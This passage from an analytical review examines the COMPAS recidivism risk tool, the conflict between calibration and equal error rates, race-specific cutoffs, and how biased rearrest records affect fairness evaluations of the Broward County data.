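| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 ÷ 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 ÷ 505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 ÷ 966 = 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 45% | 23% |

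If a tool had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both races, the last two factors would multiply to 0.433 for everyone. Multiplying that by the odds of a new arrest, which are 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for white defendants, gives false positive rates of 46% and 28%. The difference in base rates alone produces this gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 21 points in the real data.

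In this example one false positive rate is 1.63 times the other, which is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a new arrest. The real ratio is 1.91, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did. Correcting ProPublica's data error does not remove the conflict. The base rates fall to 43% and 30%, but the ratio of the odds rises to about 1.8.

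A tool can avoid the conflict if its flags are never wrong, because the false positive rate is then zero for both groups. No existing recidivism tool comes close. Otherwise a designer has to give something up, and Chouldechova works through the choices. The designer can keep the predictive values equal and match the false positive rates by failing to flag more of the people who are rearrested in the group with the higher base rate. In Broward, the tool would have to miss nearly 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, up from 28%. The designer can instead match the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. Equalizing both error rates means accepting unequal predictive values.

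### The theorem on calibration and balance

The equation applies to a single cutoff, but COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10. For such a scale, the natural version of Northpointe's test is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whatever their race. COMPAS nearly meets this requirement. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among people in Broward who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

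Calibrated scores can still give unequal predictive values at a cutoff. Based on figures that Flores and colleagues published, about 55% of people with Medium scores and 75% of those with High scores had a new arrest. High scores make up about 46% of the higher-risk ratings among Black defendants and 31% among white defendants. If the 55% and 75% rates held exactly for each race, the predictive values would be about 64% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. The actual values are 63% and 59%. So most of the difference that Hamilton found statistically significant could arise even if every score meant the same risk for both races.

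Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result. They treat each score as a probability and consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, of the people who receive a score of 0.3, 30% have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
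- **Balance for the positive class.** People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend error-rate balance to scores without a cutoff. The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people with no new arrest and y the average score of those with one. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

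x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

With the Broward base rates, this becomes x = 1.059(1 − y) for Black defendants and x = 0.649(1 − y) for white defendants. Balance requires the same x and the same y in both equations. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who will be arrested scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

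COMPAS deciles are ranks, not probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But we can relabel each decile with the share of its members who were arrested again. If that share is the same for both races, the relabeled scores are calibrated and the theorem applies.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Neither is true of COMPAS, because the base rates are 12 points apart and it classifies about 65% of people correctly. The results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so a judge or probation officer whose private estimates were calibrated would face the same conflict.

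The exception for equal base rates is of limited use. Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a method that works in that case gives everybody the same score, which would be useless to a court. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. That group had a higher false positive rate even though the cutoff was the same for both.

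### Equal error rates with different cutoffs

An agency that wanted equal error rates could apply different cutoffs to Black and white defendants. For example, it could still count white defendants as higher risk from a score of 5, but count Black defendants as higher risk only from a score of 7. Readers can test such cutoffs using the decile tables that Northpointe published in its reply to ProPublica.

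| | Black, cutoff 5 | Black, cutoff 7 | White, cutoff 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 25% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest who were flagged | 72% | 51% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 69% | 59% |

The error rates are now almost equal, but the gap between the predictive values has grown from four points to ten. A higher-risk rating now means a noticeably higher chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant than for a white one.

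Changing a single cutoff nearly equalises both error rates because COMPAS ranks people about equally well within each race, which Northpointe had used as evidence that the tool was fair. For each cutoff for white defendants, there is therefore likely to be a cutoff for Black defendants with similar error rates. If COMPAS had ranked one race much better than the other, no pair of cutoffs could have matched both rates.

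About 750 Black defendants with scores of 5 or 6 lose the higher-risk label. The change corrects the label for about 360 of them, who had no new arrest. About 400 did have one and are now wrongly labeled lower-risk. The change mainly replaces wrong flags with missed arrests, so total mistakes about Black defendants rise only slightly, from 1,337 to roughly 1,380. White defendants with a 5 or 6 keep the higher-risk label, although their chance of a new arrest is about the same as that of the Black defendants who lose it.

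### What the theorems do not show

A calibrated tool can still discriminate, so Northpointe's defenders cannot clear COMPAS just by showing that such a tool must have unequal error rates when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. A dishonest official wants to release every white defendant while appearing to apply the same rule to everyone, which is to detain anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses past arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%.

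These scores are calibrated because, among both Black and white defendants, 20% of those labeled 20% reoffend. Yet the Black defendants labeled 40% go to jail, while no white defendant does, however long their record. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which American lenders turned away creditworthy minority applicants because they judged whole neighbourhoods by coarse information.

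They know of no evidence that any organisation has built a risk score this way on purpose, but say carelessness could have a similar effect. Northpointe's equal AUCs are some reassurance, since a tool that discarded information about white defendants would probably rank them less accurately than Black defendants. Equal AUCs do not rule out the problem, though, because nobody knows how accurately the best possible tool would rank each group. Calibration to arrests is also weak evidence of fairness if arrest records misrepresent who offends.

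The theorems rule out equal false positive rates under certain conditions, but they also don't fix the size of the gap, which can be much smaller with a more accurate tool. In the earlier example, with a false negative rate of 35% for both races, raising the predictive value from 60% to 80% lowers the false positive rates from 46% and 28% to 17% and 11%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 7, although the higher rate is still 1.63 times the lower one.

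COMPAS could have predicted somewhat better in Broward. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to the county's data on violent arrests and got an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. That small gain would not close much of the gap.

Tools with the same accuracy can also differ in how they treat each race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, draw on research showing that many models usually predict an outcome equally well. They support a legal duty on developers to look for the model with the smallest racial disparity among those that are equally accurate. The theorems do not justify skipping that search, though it could not produce a tool that passes every test.

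Differences in criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony or misdemeanour, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. As with ProPublica's regression, inputs such as schooling and work probably explain some of the remaining gap.

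### What equal error rates would cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure what a court would lose by equalising false positive rates. They imagine a policymaker who weighs the benefit of preventing violent crime against a harm, c, for each person detained. Detaining a defendant is worthwhile when the probability that they will commit a violent crime exceeds c. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is therefore a single cutoff for everyone.

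They then prove that if false positive rates must be equal, the best rule detains everyone above a risk cutoff, which generally differs by race. A rule without cutoffs would detain some people while releasing riskier members of the same race. By swapping some of them, the court could detain more people who would have committed a violent crime while keeping the same false positive rate.

To estimate the tradeoff, they used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, with arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. They estimated risk with their own model, which left out race, rather than with COMPAS scores. They required each rule to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated Medium or High for violence. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, using 70% to build the model and set the cutoffs and 30% to test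 them.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single cutoff would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to the single cutoff, so for every 100 violent crimes released defendants would commit under that rule, they would commit about 107 with equal false positive rates. The single cutoff also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no violent arrest, the figures are 32% and 14%.

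The 7% figure is a reasonable sign that the conflict has practical consequences, but it is a rough estimate. The table gives no margin of error. The calculation counts violent arrests over two years, while pretrial detention usually ends much sooner, so jailing someone before trial would prevent only some of those arrests. The calculation also equalises only false positive rates, which is half of error-rate balance. It holds the number of detainees fixed, so each low-risk white defendant the rule detains replaces a higher-risk Black defendant it releases. A court that equalised the rates by releasing more people would face a different trade-off.

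Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that studies like this one use arrest data to measure the harm from a fairness requirement, although courts want to prevent crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some Black defendants with high scores have a high risk of arrest but a much lower risk of committing a crime. Releasing them would add little danger to the public, even though it would make the model look less accurate. A fairness requirement might then bring the predictions closer to actual offending.

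This argument is sound, but how far it applies depends on how badly arrests misrepresent offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness requirement could correct too much or too little, and conclude that it does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already acknowledged that heavier policing could distort their data. They chose violent arrests partly because they thought these were less prone to this.

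Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own experiment gives their argument little support. They trained models on Broward data, adjusted one until it rated Black defendants and other defendants low risk at nearly the same rate, and checked its ratings against later arrests. After the adjustment, the number of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among others. The number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250 among Black defendants and from 124 to 171 among others. These results are easy to misread in the article, because this part of it uses "false positive" for someone wrongly rated *low* risk, the reverse of the usual meaning and of the article's earlier definition.

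The model achieved this by rating about 98% of people in each group low risk. It flagged only 20 of the 441 people who had a new arrest, so a court could get almost the same result without using a tool.

They also tried a model meant to have equal error rates, which is closer to ProPublica's test. Its overall accuracy against later arrests fell from 75% to 74% for Black defendants and stayed at 78% after rounding for others. But its error rates were far from equal. It wrongly flagged 8% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with 3% of the others, and it missed 51% of the Black defendants who had one, compared with 72% of the others. This is probably because the training records contained COMPAS scores and not later arrests, so the adjustment equalised errors in reproducing the scores. The experiment therefore does not show how equal error rates would affect accuracy.

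### Which defendants should a tool treat alike?

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that the disparity comes from prediction itself. Every prediction is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. If Black people had more arrests than white people in the past data, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether it comes from software or from a judge relying on experience and a criminal record. Mayson says that changing the algorithm to hide the disparity would be like bending a mirror because we dislike what it reflects.

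Mayson accepts that arrests may misrepresent crime, but disagrees with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai about what follows. Correcting the scores requires knowing the size of the distortion, and almost nobody does. Mayson would therefore stop predicting arrests for minor offences and try to predict serious crime, or give up prediction where the data cannot support it. This is a strong objection to using equal error rates as a remedy for biased policing, since nothing guarantees that the adjustment will match the bias.

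Mayson also doubts that equal error rates would help Black communities. Equal false negative rates mean missing the same *share* of new arrests in each group, which is a larger number in the group with more arrests. With cutoffs of 7 and 5, the tool would miss about 930 new arrests among Black defendants, up from 532, compared with 461 among white defendants. If the victims of those missed crimes live mostly in the same communities, the change could hurt the people it was meant to protect. But a wrongful jailing and a missed arrest for a minor offence are very different harms, so comparing the numbers does not settle whether the change is worthwhile.

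The deeper disagreement is over what makes two defendants alike. Mayson holds that, in risk assessment, people who pose the same risk are alike and a tool must treat them the same. Equal error rates instead require equal treatment of groups with the same eventual outcome, which nobody knows when the tool assigns its scores. Suppose the cutoff for "high risk" is 15% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. A white defendant with a 20% risk is then labeled high risk, but a Black defendant with the same risk is not. Mayson regards this as a rejection of risk assessment and thinks people who want to reject it should say so openly.

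That is a persuasive argument about how to score one person, but a weaker one against examining error rates afterwards. An agency that has used a tool for two years knows the outcomes and can reasonably ask which people were harmed by its mistakes.

Chouldechova shows how directly unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose defendants rated low-risk are released and those rated higher-risk spend twelve months in custody. With ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again spend an average of 5.4 months in custody, compared with 2.8 months for their white counterparts. The difference is twelve months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Under real sentencing rules, a rating would rarely have so large an effect. Chouldechova also excludes uses in which a high score leads to extra help, where a mistaken high score may even benefit the defendant.

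*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, by the law professor Deborah Hellman, defends error rates as evidence about fairness. It focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system trades one kind of mistake against the other. A much higher ratio for one group is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

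Equalising the error rates would not equalise the ratio of wrong flags to missed arrests. With a cutoff of 7, the ratio among Black defendants falls to about one wrong flag for every two missed arrests, lower than for white defendants. Mayson cites a study by the criminologist Richard Berk in which making the ratio equal across races widened the gap in false positive rates from 12 percentage points to 14. So people who think mistakes are the best evidence of unfairness still have to decide which comparison of mistakes matters.

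The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), argues that unequal error rates can occur without any unfairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each person holding a coin whose chance of landing heads is known exactly. An algorithm predicts heads for any coin whose chance is above 50%. In an example with invented numbers, Room A has ten coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten with a 20% chance, while Room B has ten at 60% and ten at 40%.

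On average, each room gets ten heads and ten tails. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for two of the ten people whose coins land tails in Room A, and for four of the ten in Room B. Room B's false positive rate is twice Room A's, even though the predictor uses the best possible information about each person and ignores which room they are in. Hedden concludes that, of the common statistical tests, only calibration could plausibly be a requirement of fairness.

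The example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It has less force against Hellman, who treats them only as a reason for suspicion. The coins give no grounds for suspicion, because their stated chances are correct and no injustice produced them. COMPAS scores are estimates from a questionnaire, and critics dispute both the arrest data behind them and the reasons some people have longer records. When nobody can check a person's true risk, a large gap in error rates is a good reason to look more closely at the inputs, the data and what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

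### The law on race-specific cutoffs

Even an agency convinced that error rates should be equal would face a constitutional problem. A rule that flags white defendants at 5 and Black defendants at 7 can treat two people with the same score differently because of race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. To pass, the government must show that the racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

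COMPAS already does something similar with sex by using separate norm groups for women and men. But courts review classifications by sex less strictly than classifications by race, so this practice offers little legal protection to an agency that wanted to do the same with race.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think the legal obstacle is smaller than many assume. They rely on Hellman's argument that designers may use race to decide which other facts a tool should consider without necessarily treating anyone differently because of race. For example, a designer might find that unstable housing predicts new arrests for white people but not for Black people, and adjust the tool accordingly. They add that race already causes higher COMPAS scores, so removing that effect would end unequal treatment.

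Their evidence for this causal claim is weak. They compared Black defendants with similar defendants of other races and estimated that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list do not include prior offences, one of the strongest influences on the scores. Hellman's argument is more promising, but it covers the use of race in *designing* a tool and gives much less support to a rule under which a defendant's race decides whether a score of 6 counts as higher risk.

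### A test for each decision

The case for calibration is strongest when a judge reads one person's score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different risks for different groups, its user has a clear incentive to treat them differently. A judge who knew that a 6 meant a lower risk for Black defendants than for others would have reason to adjust each score by race, which a common scale should prevent. Calibration should therefore be a minimum requirement for any score that officials apply to individuals, along with checks that the tool has not left out useful information about one group.

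Error rates should carry more weight when an agency decides whether to use a tool, where to set the cutoff and what a higher-risk rating leads to. These choices determine how many people the tool wrongly flags and how much that harms them.

Error rates can have this role without race-specific cutoffs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest several changes that would apply to everyone, such as collecting better data or raising the cutoff for detention. In Broward, counting only High scores as higher risk would wrongly flag far fewer people of either race, but it would miss most of those who are later rearrested.

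The agency can also change the consequences of a high-risk rating. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision instead of jail, and Mayson would make support the normal response to high risk. A wrong rating would then do less damage, though the COMPAS scores would not change and the error rates would remain unequal.

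## Whether rearrest records measure reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both tested COMPAS against records of new arrests, so every base rate, error rate and predictive value in their dispute depends on those records. Arrest records measure reoffending imperfectly because many crimes never reach the police, many that do never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the records distort the comparison between the groups, and a fairness test that uses the same records cannot detect the distortion.

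### Equal offending, unequal arrests

In an invented example, two groups have 1,200 people each, and half of each group commits a new offence within two years. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. A risk score rates everyone High or Low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated High | 800 | 300 |
| High, with a new arrest | 384 (48%) | 144 (48%) |
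| High, with a new offence | 480 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| Rated Low | 400 | 900 |
| Low, with a new arrest | 96 (24%) | 216 (24%) |
| Low, with a new offence | 120 (30%) | 360 (40%) |
| Everyone with a new arrest | 480 (40%) | 360 (30%) |
| Everyone with a new offence | 600 (50%) | 600 (50%) |

This score fully meets Northpointe's standard, because people rated High have a 48% chance of a new arrest in either group. But their chance of a new offence is 60% in group A and 80% in group B, so the score overstates group A's risk relative to group B's. It rates two thirds of group A High but only a quarter of group B.

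If police arrest members of one group more readily, those people will have longer arrest records, and a tool that uses past arrests to predict future ones will give them higher scores, even if nobody intends it. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites Sandra Mayson's experience as a public defender in New Orleans. Mayson saw three past arrests as a bad sign about a white man but learned little from them about a Black man, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

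The false positive rates in the example also depend on the measure. They are 58% for group A and 19% for group B when measured by arrests, and 53% and 10% when measured by offences, which makes the gap slightly wider. The gap is large even though the two groups' true base rates are equal, whereas Northpointe attributed the gap in Broward to different base rates.

If the groups' true rates of offending differ, calibration and equal error rates conflict even with perfect records of offending. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) therefore goes a little too far in concluding from the problems with rearrest records that both are the wrong tests for COMPAS, which would make the conflict between them irrelevant.

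### How much hidden reoffending would change the Broward results

Nobody can count the offences missing from the Broward records, but researchers can calculate how many would overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* by assuming that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, they treated Black defendants' records as complete, so the hidden white reoffenders represent how much more reoffending police miss among white defendants than among Black defendants.

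COMPAS easily passes the researchers' first test of calibration on the recorded arrests. It would fail if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended undetected. Those 20 are fewer than 1% of the white defendants, but hidden reoffending affects the result most at a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races is already largest. When the researchers allowed at most one hidden reoffender for every ten recorded ones at any score, 30 were enough to make COMPAS fail. In a second test, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, and might fail at 7% whatever those defendants' scores.

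Undetected reoffending also makes Northpointe's finding of equal AUCs for Black and white defendants less certain. The recorded AUC for white defendants is about 0.69, but if 5% of them reoffended without being rearrested, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

ProPublica's finding holds up better. If white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, about 12% of white defendants must have reoffended without being detected. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's counts then gives white defendants a false positive rate between 5% and 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with 28%. Both gaps remain no matter which white defendants reoffended undetected, and for most of the possibilities they are larger than the gaps in the recorded data.

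A rougher calculation shows how biased arrests would have to be to reverse Northpointe's result. After correction for ProPublica's data error, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating were arrested again. If police were about 12% more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a white one (45% against 40%, for example), a higher-risk rating would mean the same chance of a new offence for both groups. For low ratings, the chances would be equal if police were about 27% more likely to catch a Black reoffender. Above 27%, COMPAS would overstate Black defendants' risk at both ratings.

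### Drug arrests and violent arrests

Whether police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones depends heavily on the offence, and the evidence that they are is strongest for drugs. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to have been arrested for drugs.

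Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much such differences affect risk scores. They needed tools whose formulas anyone can reproduce, which ruled out COMPAS, so they calculated four other scores, including two from the Public Safety Assessment, for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex and age band with similar arrests, but only by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

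The researchers then used national surveys of offenders and victims to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest, by race, sex and age. They added simulated undetected offences to people's records and matched people again, this time on offences. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. A white person with the same number of offences as a Black person tends to have fewer arrests, and therefore a lower score.

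The size of the increase is uncertain, because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one Texas county and had to guess which people committed the undetected offences. The result persisted when they varied those guesses. The Public Safety Assessment's score for violent arrests showed a smaller gap than its score for any arrest. The researchers think this is because drug and drink-driving arrests affect the any-arrest score more.

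The usual reply to critics of rearrest data is that arrests for serious violence are a fairly reliable measure. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that these arrests could be an almost racially unbiased sign of who commits violent crime. Victims describe roughly the same racial mix of offenders as arrest records show, and police have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

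*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The study included only cases with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of offences that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
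|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For violent offenses, police arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. The gap was especially clear for robbery and assault. Much of it comes from where people live. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 54% of them led to an arrest. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

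The paper offers two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. A regression could not show how much race itself matters, because the estimated effect changed in size and even direction depending on the sample of crimes used.

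The reply is therefore partly right. These figures show no sign that police over-arrest Black people for violence, and the differences for murder and rape are small. But the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest depends on where it happens and what kind of crime it is, and the data leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations.

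It is unclear how far this applies to Broward, since Florida was not among the 16 states. If the national pattern held there, arrests would understate violent reoffending by Black defendants relative to white defendants. But differences between cities like Memphis and Nashville would not affect a single county like Broward, though policing can also vary within a county.

The reply gives little support for using arrests to judge the general recidivism scale, on which ProPublica based its main finding. In ProPublica's files, 45% of people had a new arrest for any crime, but only 11% had one for a violent crime. Most of the arrests used to check the general scores were therefore for nonviolent offences, where the case for trusting arrests is weaker.

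### ProPublica's count of arrests

ProPublica's two-year file was wrong even as a record of arrests. Barenstein found that it wrongly included 998 people who had a new arrest but less than two years of follow-up, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

The mistake is easy to see when people are grouped by assessment date. Among people assessed in each quarter from January 2013 to March 2014, between 35% and 38% had a new arrest. In the next quarter the share jumped to 99%, and then to 100%. Barenstein also checked the result with a survival analysis, which can use each person's record, however long it is. On ProPublica's full file of 10,331 people, it gave a two-year rate of 34%, close to the corrected figure.

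The error distorts the predictive values Northpointe relied on, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's main finding. It also lowers the score at which people with a new arrest begin to outnumber those without one. In ProPublica's file, that score is about 5, where the higher-risk category starts. In the corrected file it is almost 7, so most people with a 5 or a 6 had no new arrest within two years.

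Other researchers repeated the error when they used the data. Barenstein redrew charts by Chouldechova and by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and found that the rearrest rates had been too high but the comparison between races looked much the same. ProPublica's two-year file for violent arrests has the same error, so its figure of 20% for the share of higher-risk violence ratings that proved correct is probably also too high.

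The corrected data still have some smaller defects. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of assessment, and for no clear reason it left 756 people out of the two-year files. Because the records come from Florida, they may miss people who moved away and were arrested in another state.

### A test of whether the scores measure age instead

A score can predict arrests and still mainly reflect something other than a tendency to reoffend, such as youth, which raises a COMPAS score a great deal. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, January 2026) proposed a test for this problem. *Discriminant validity* is a psychology term for the requirement that a measure not capture something it is not meant to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression.

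Coston tested whether COMPAS decile scores predict a new arrest within two years better than they predict whether a defendant is under 25 or whether a defendant is Black. Coston used a separate part of the data to convert each score into three probabilities, one for each outcome, then measured how wrong each probability was for each person using log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. COMPAS passes only if a statistical test finds that the losses for rearrest are reliably smaller than those for age and race.

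COMPAS did not pass the test for either age or race. For age, the p-value was about 1, so there was no sign that the scores predicted rearrest better than youth did. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that Coston set to account for running two tests. Coston says the age result casts doubt on whether COMPAS does more than identify young defendants. She also calls a failure inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid passing a bad tool and may fail a good one. A model that Coston trained on the Broward data also failed the age test, so the result is not specific to Northpointe's formula.

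The result for age is weaker than it sounds, because log loss tends to be smaller for rarer outcomes. Ignoring the scores and giving every defendant the same probability, equal to the overall rate, would produce a log loss of 0.69 for an outcome that half of them have and 0.50 for one that a fifth have. Even among the highest-scoring tenth of defendants, only a third were under 25, so being under 25 is much rarer than having a new arrest. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but this does not remove the rarer outcome's advantage. Coston found an average difference in loss of 0.14 for age, and the difference in base rates could account for all of it.

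The AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, gives a different result. It was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS was thus about as good at identifying young defendants as at identifying those who would have a new arrest. The scores follow age closely, but this does not make them invalid, since young people do have more new arrests.

The race result could easily have been different. If race had been the only comparison, the usual limit of 0.05 would have applied and COMPAS would have passed. Coston also does not cite Barenstein's correction, which lowers the rearrest rate and so would probably reduce the loss for rearrest. A pass would not have settled much either, because the test assumes that rearrest is an acceptable proxy for reoffending, which Coston doubts.

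### The Broward data as a test bed for fairness methods

ProPublica published its data so that others could check its work, and the files became a standard benchmark for comparing new methods with older ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) counts them among the three most common datasets in fairness research. Many of the papers that use them are about making algorithms fairer in general and have little to do with courts. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), for example, treats the recidivism labels as "ground truth" when it tests a method for learning fair rules.

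Bao and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. The group includes Sarah Desmarais, who has defended pretrial tools, and Aaron Horowitz of the ACLU, which has campaigned against them. Besides the problems with arrests, they point out that a pretrial decision concerns only the period before the case ends, but the two-year follow-up often runs longer. The race categories are unreliable, and the files treat Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. Researchers also cannot see what detained people would have done if released, so earlier decisions about whom to jail shape the data.

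A method that equalises error rates on these records may therefore leave the error rates for actual offending unequal, or widen the gap. Researchers who do not know how courts work can also misunderstand what the data mean. Bao and colleagues describe experiments that treated a high-risk rating as the desirable result for a defendant, because the dataset codes it as the "positive" label. Other experiments counted "granted bail" as a good outcome, although many defendants cannot afford bail.

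They blame the way computer scientists publish. Reviewers expect a new method to be tested on the same datasets as earlier methods, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. A free dataset that covers real people and records their race is then very convenient, and each paper that uses it gives other researchers a reason to use it too.

They advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic example and to use well-designed simulations when a paper only needs to show that a method works. They say researchers who want to make claims about courts should work with people who know the field and the data. This advice would still allow studies like Barenstein's, which examine the Broward records themselves.

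Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses the COMPAS data so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one, but warns that the files contain no reliable ground truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, credits the files with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but finds several limits to their use as a benchmark.

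There is also a technical reason for caution about results from the COMPAS data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that individual models trained on this data can differ radically from one another in their error rates for each group. When the researchers combined many models, the gap in false positive rates shrank to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, far below what much of the literature reports. This is hard to reconcile with Bratko's finding that a range of methods reproduce the racial pattern in COMPAS's errors. If a paper tests a fairness method with only one or two models, its results may reflect chance differences between models as much as the merits of the method.

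## Whether a secret formula is needed: tests against laypeople and simple rules

Some critics think the argument over error rates has distracted people from a worse fault in COMPAS, which is that outsiders cannot see how it works. Rudin and colleagues, the computer scientists who tested Northpointe's printed formula, put transparency first because people can debate a formula's fairness much more easily when they can read it, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. They also argue that a person whose freedom may depend on a score should get an explanation they can verify. Brenner et al. (2020) argue in *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that courts may violate due process by using certain proprietary models.

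Rudin and colleagues accept that a company that spent years developing a tool has a reasonable claim to protect it, but they argue that universities would develop equally accurate tools for free. They have a stake in the question, since Rudin designs simple, readable prediction models and part of the study's funding came from Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation behind the rival Public Safety Assessment. But the researchers published their code, so others can check their work.

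### Working backwards from the scores

Rudin and colleagues used ProPublica's files and probation records from the Broward clerk, which covered all four questions on criminal involvement, eight of the nine on history of violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none on work and schooling or on drugs and alcohol. An ordinary regression could therefore attribute to age the effect of a missing answer that is correlated with age. To avoid this, they looked only at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people whose scores are not raised by anything besides age.

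Through those lowest scores they fitted a line made of several straight pieces, using 100 people for the general scale and 92 for the violent one. Their equations give these raw scores for a person with the best possible answers on everything else:

| Age | General raw score | Violent raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| 25 | −1.58 | −2.86 |
| 35 | −2.12 | −3.55 |
| 50 | −2.58 | −4.17 |

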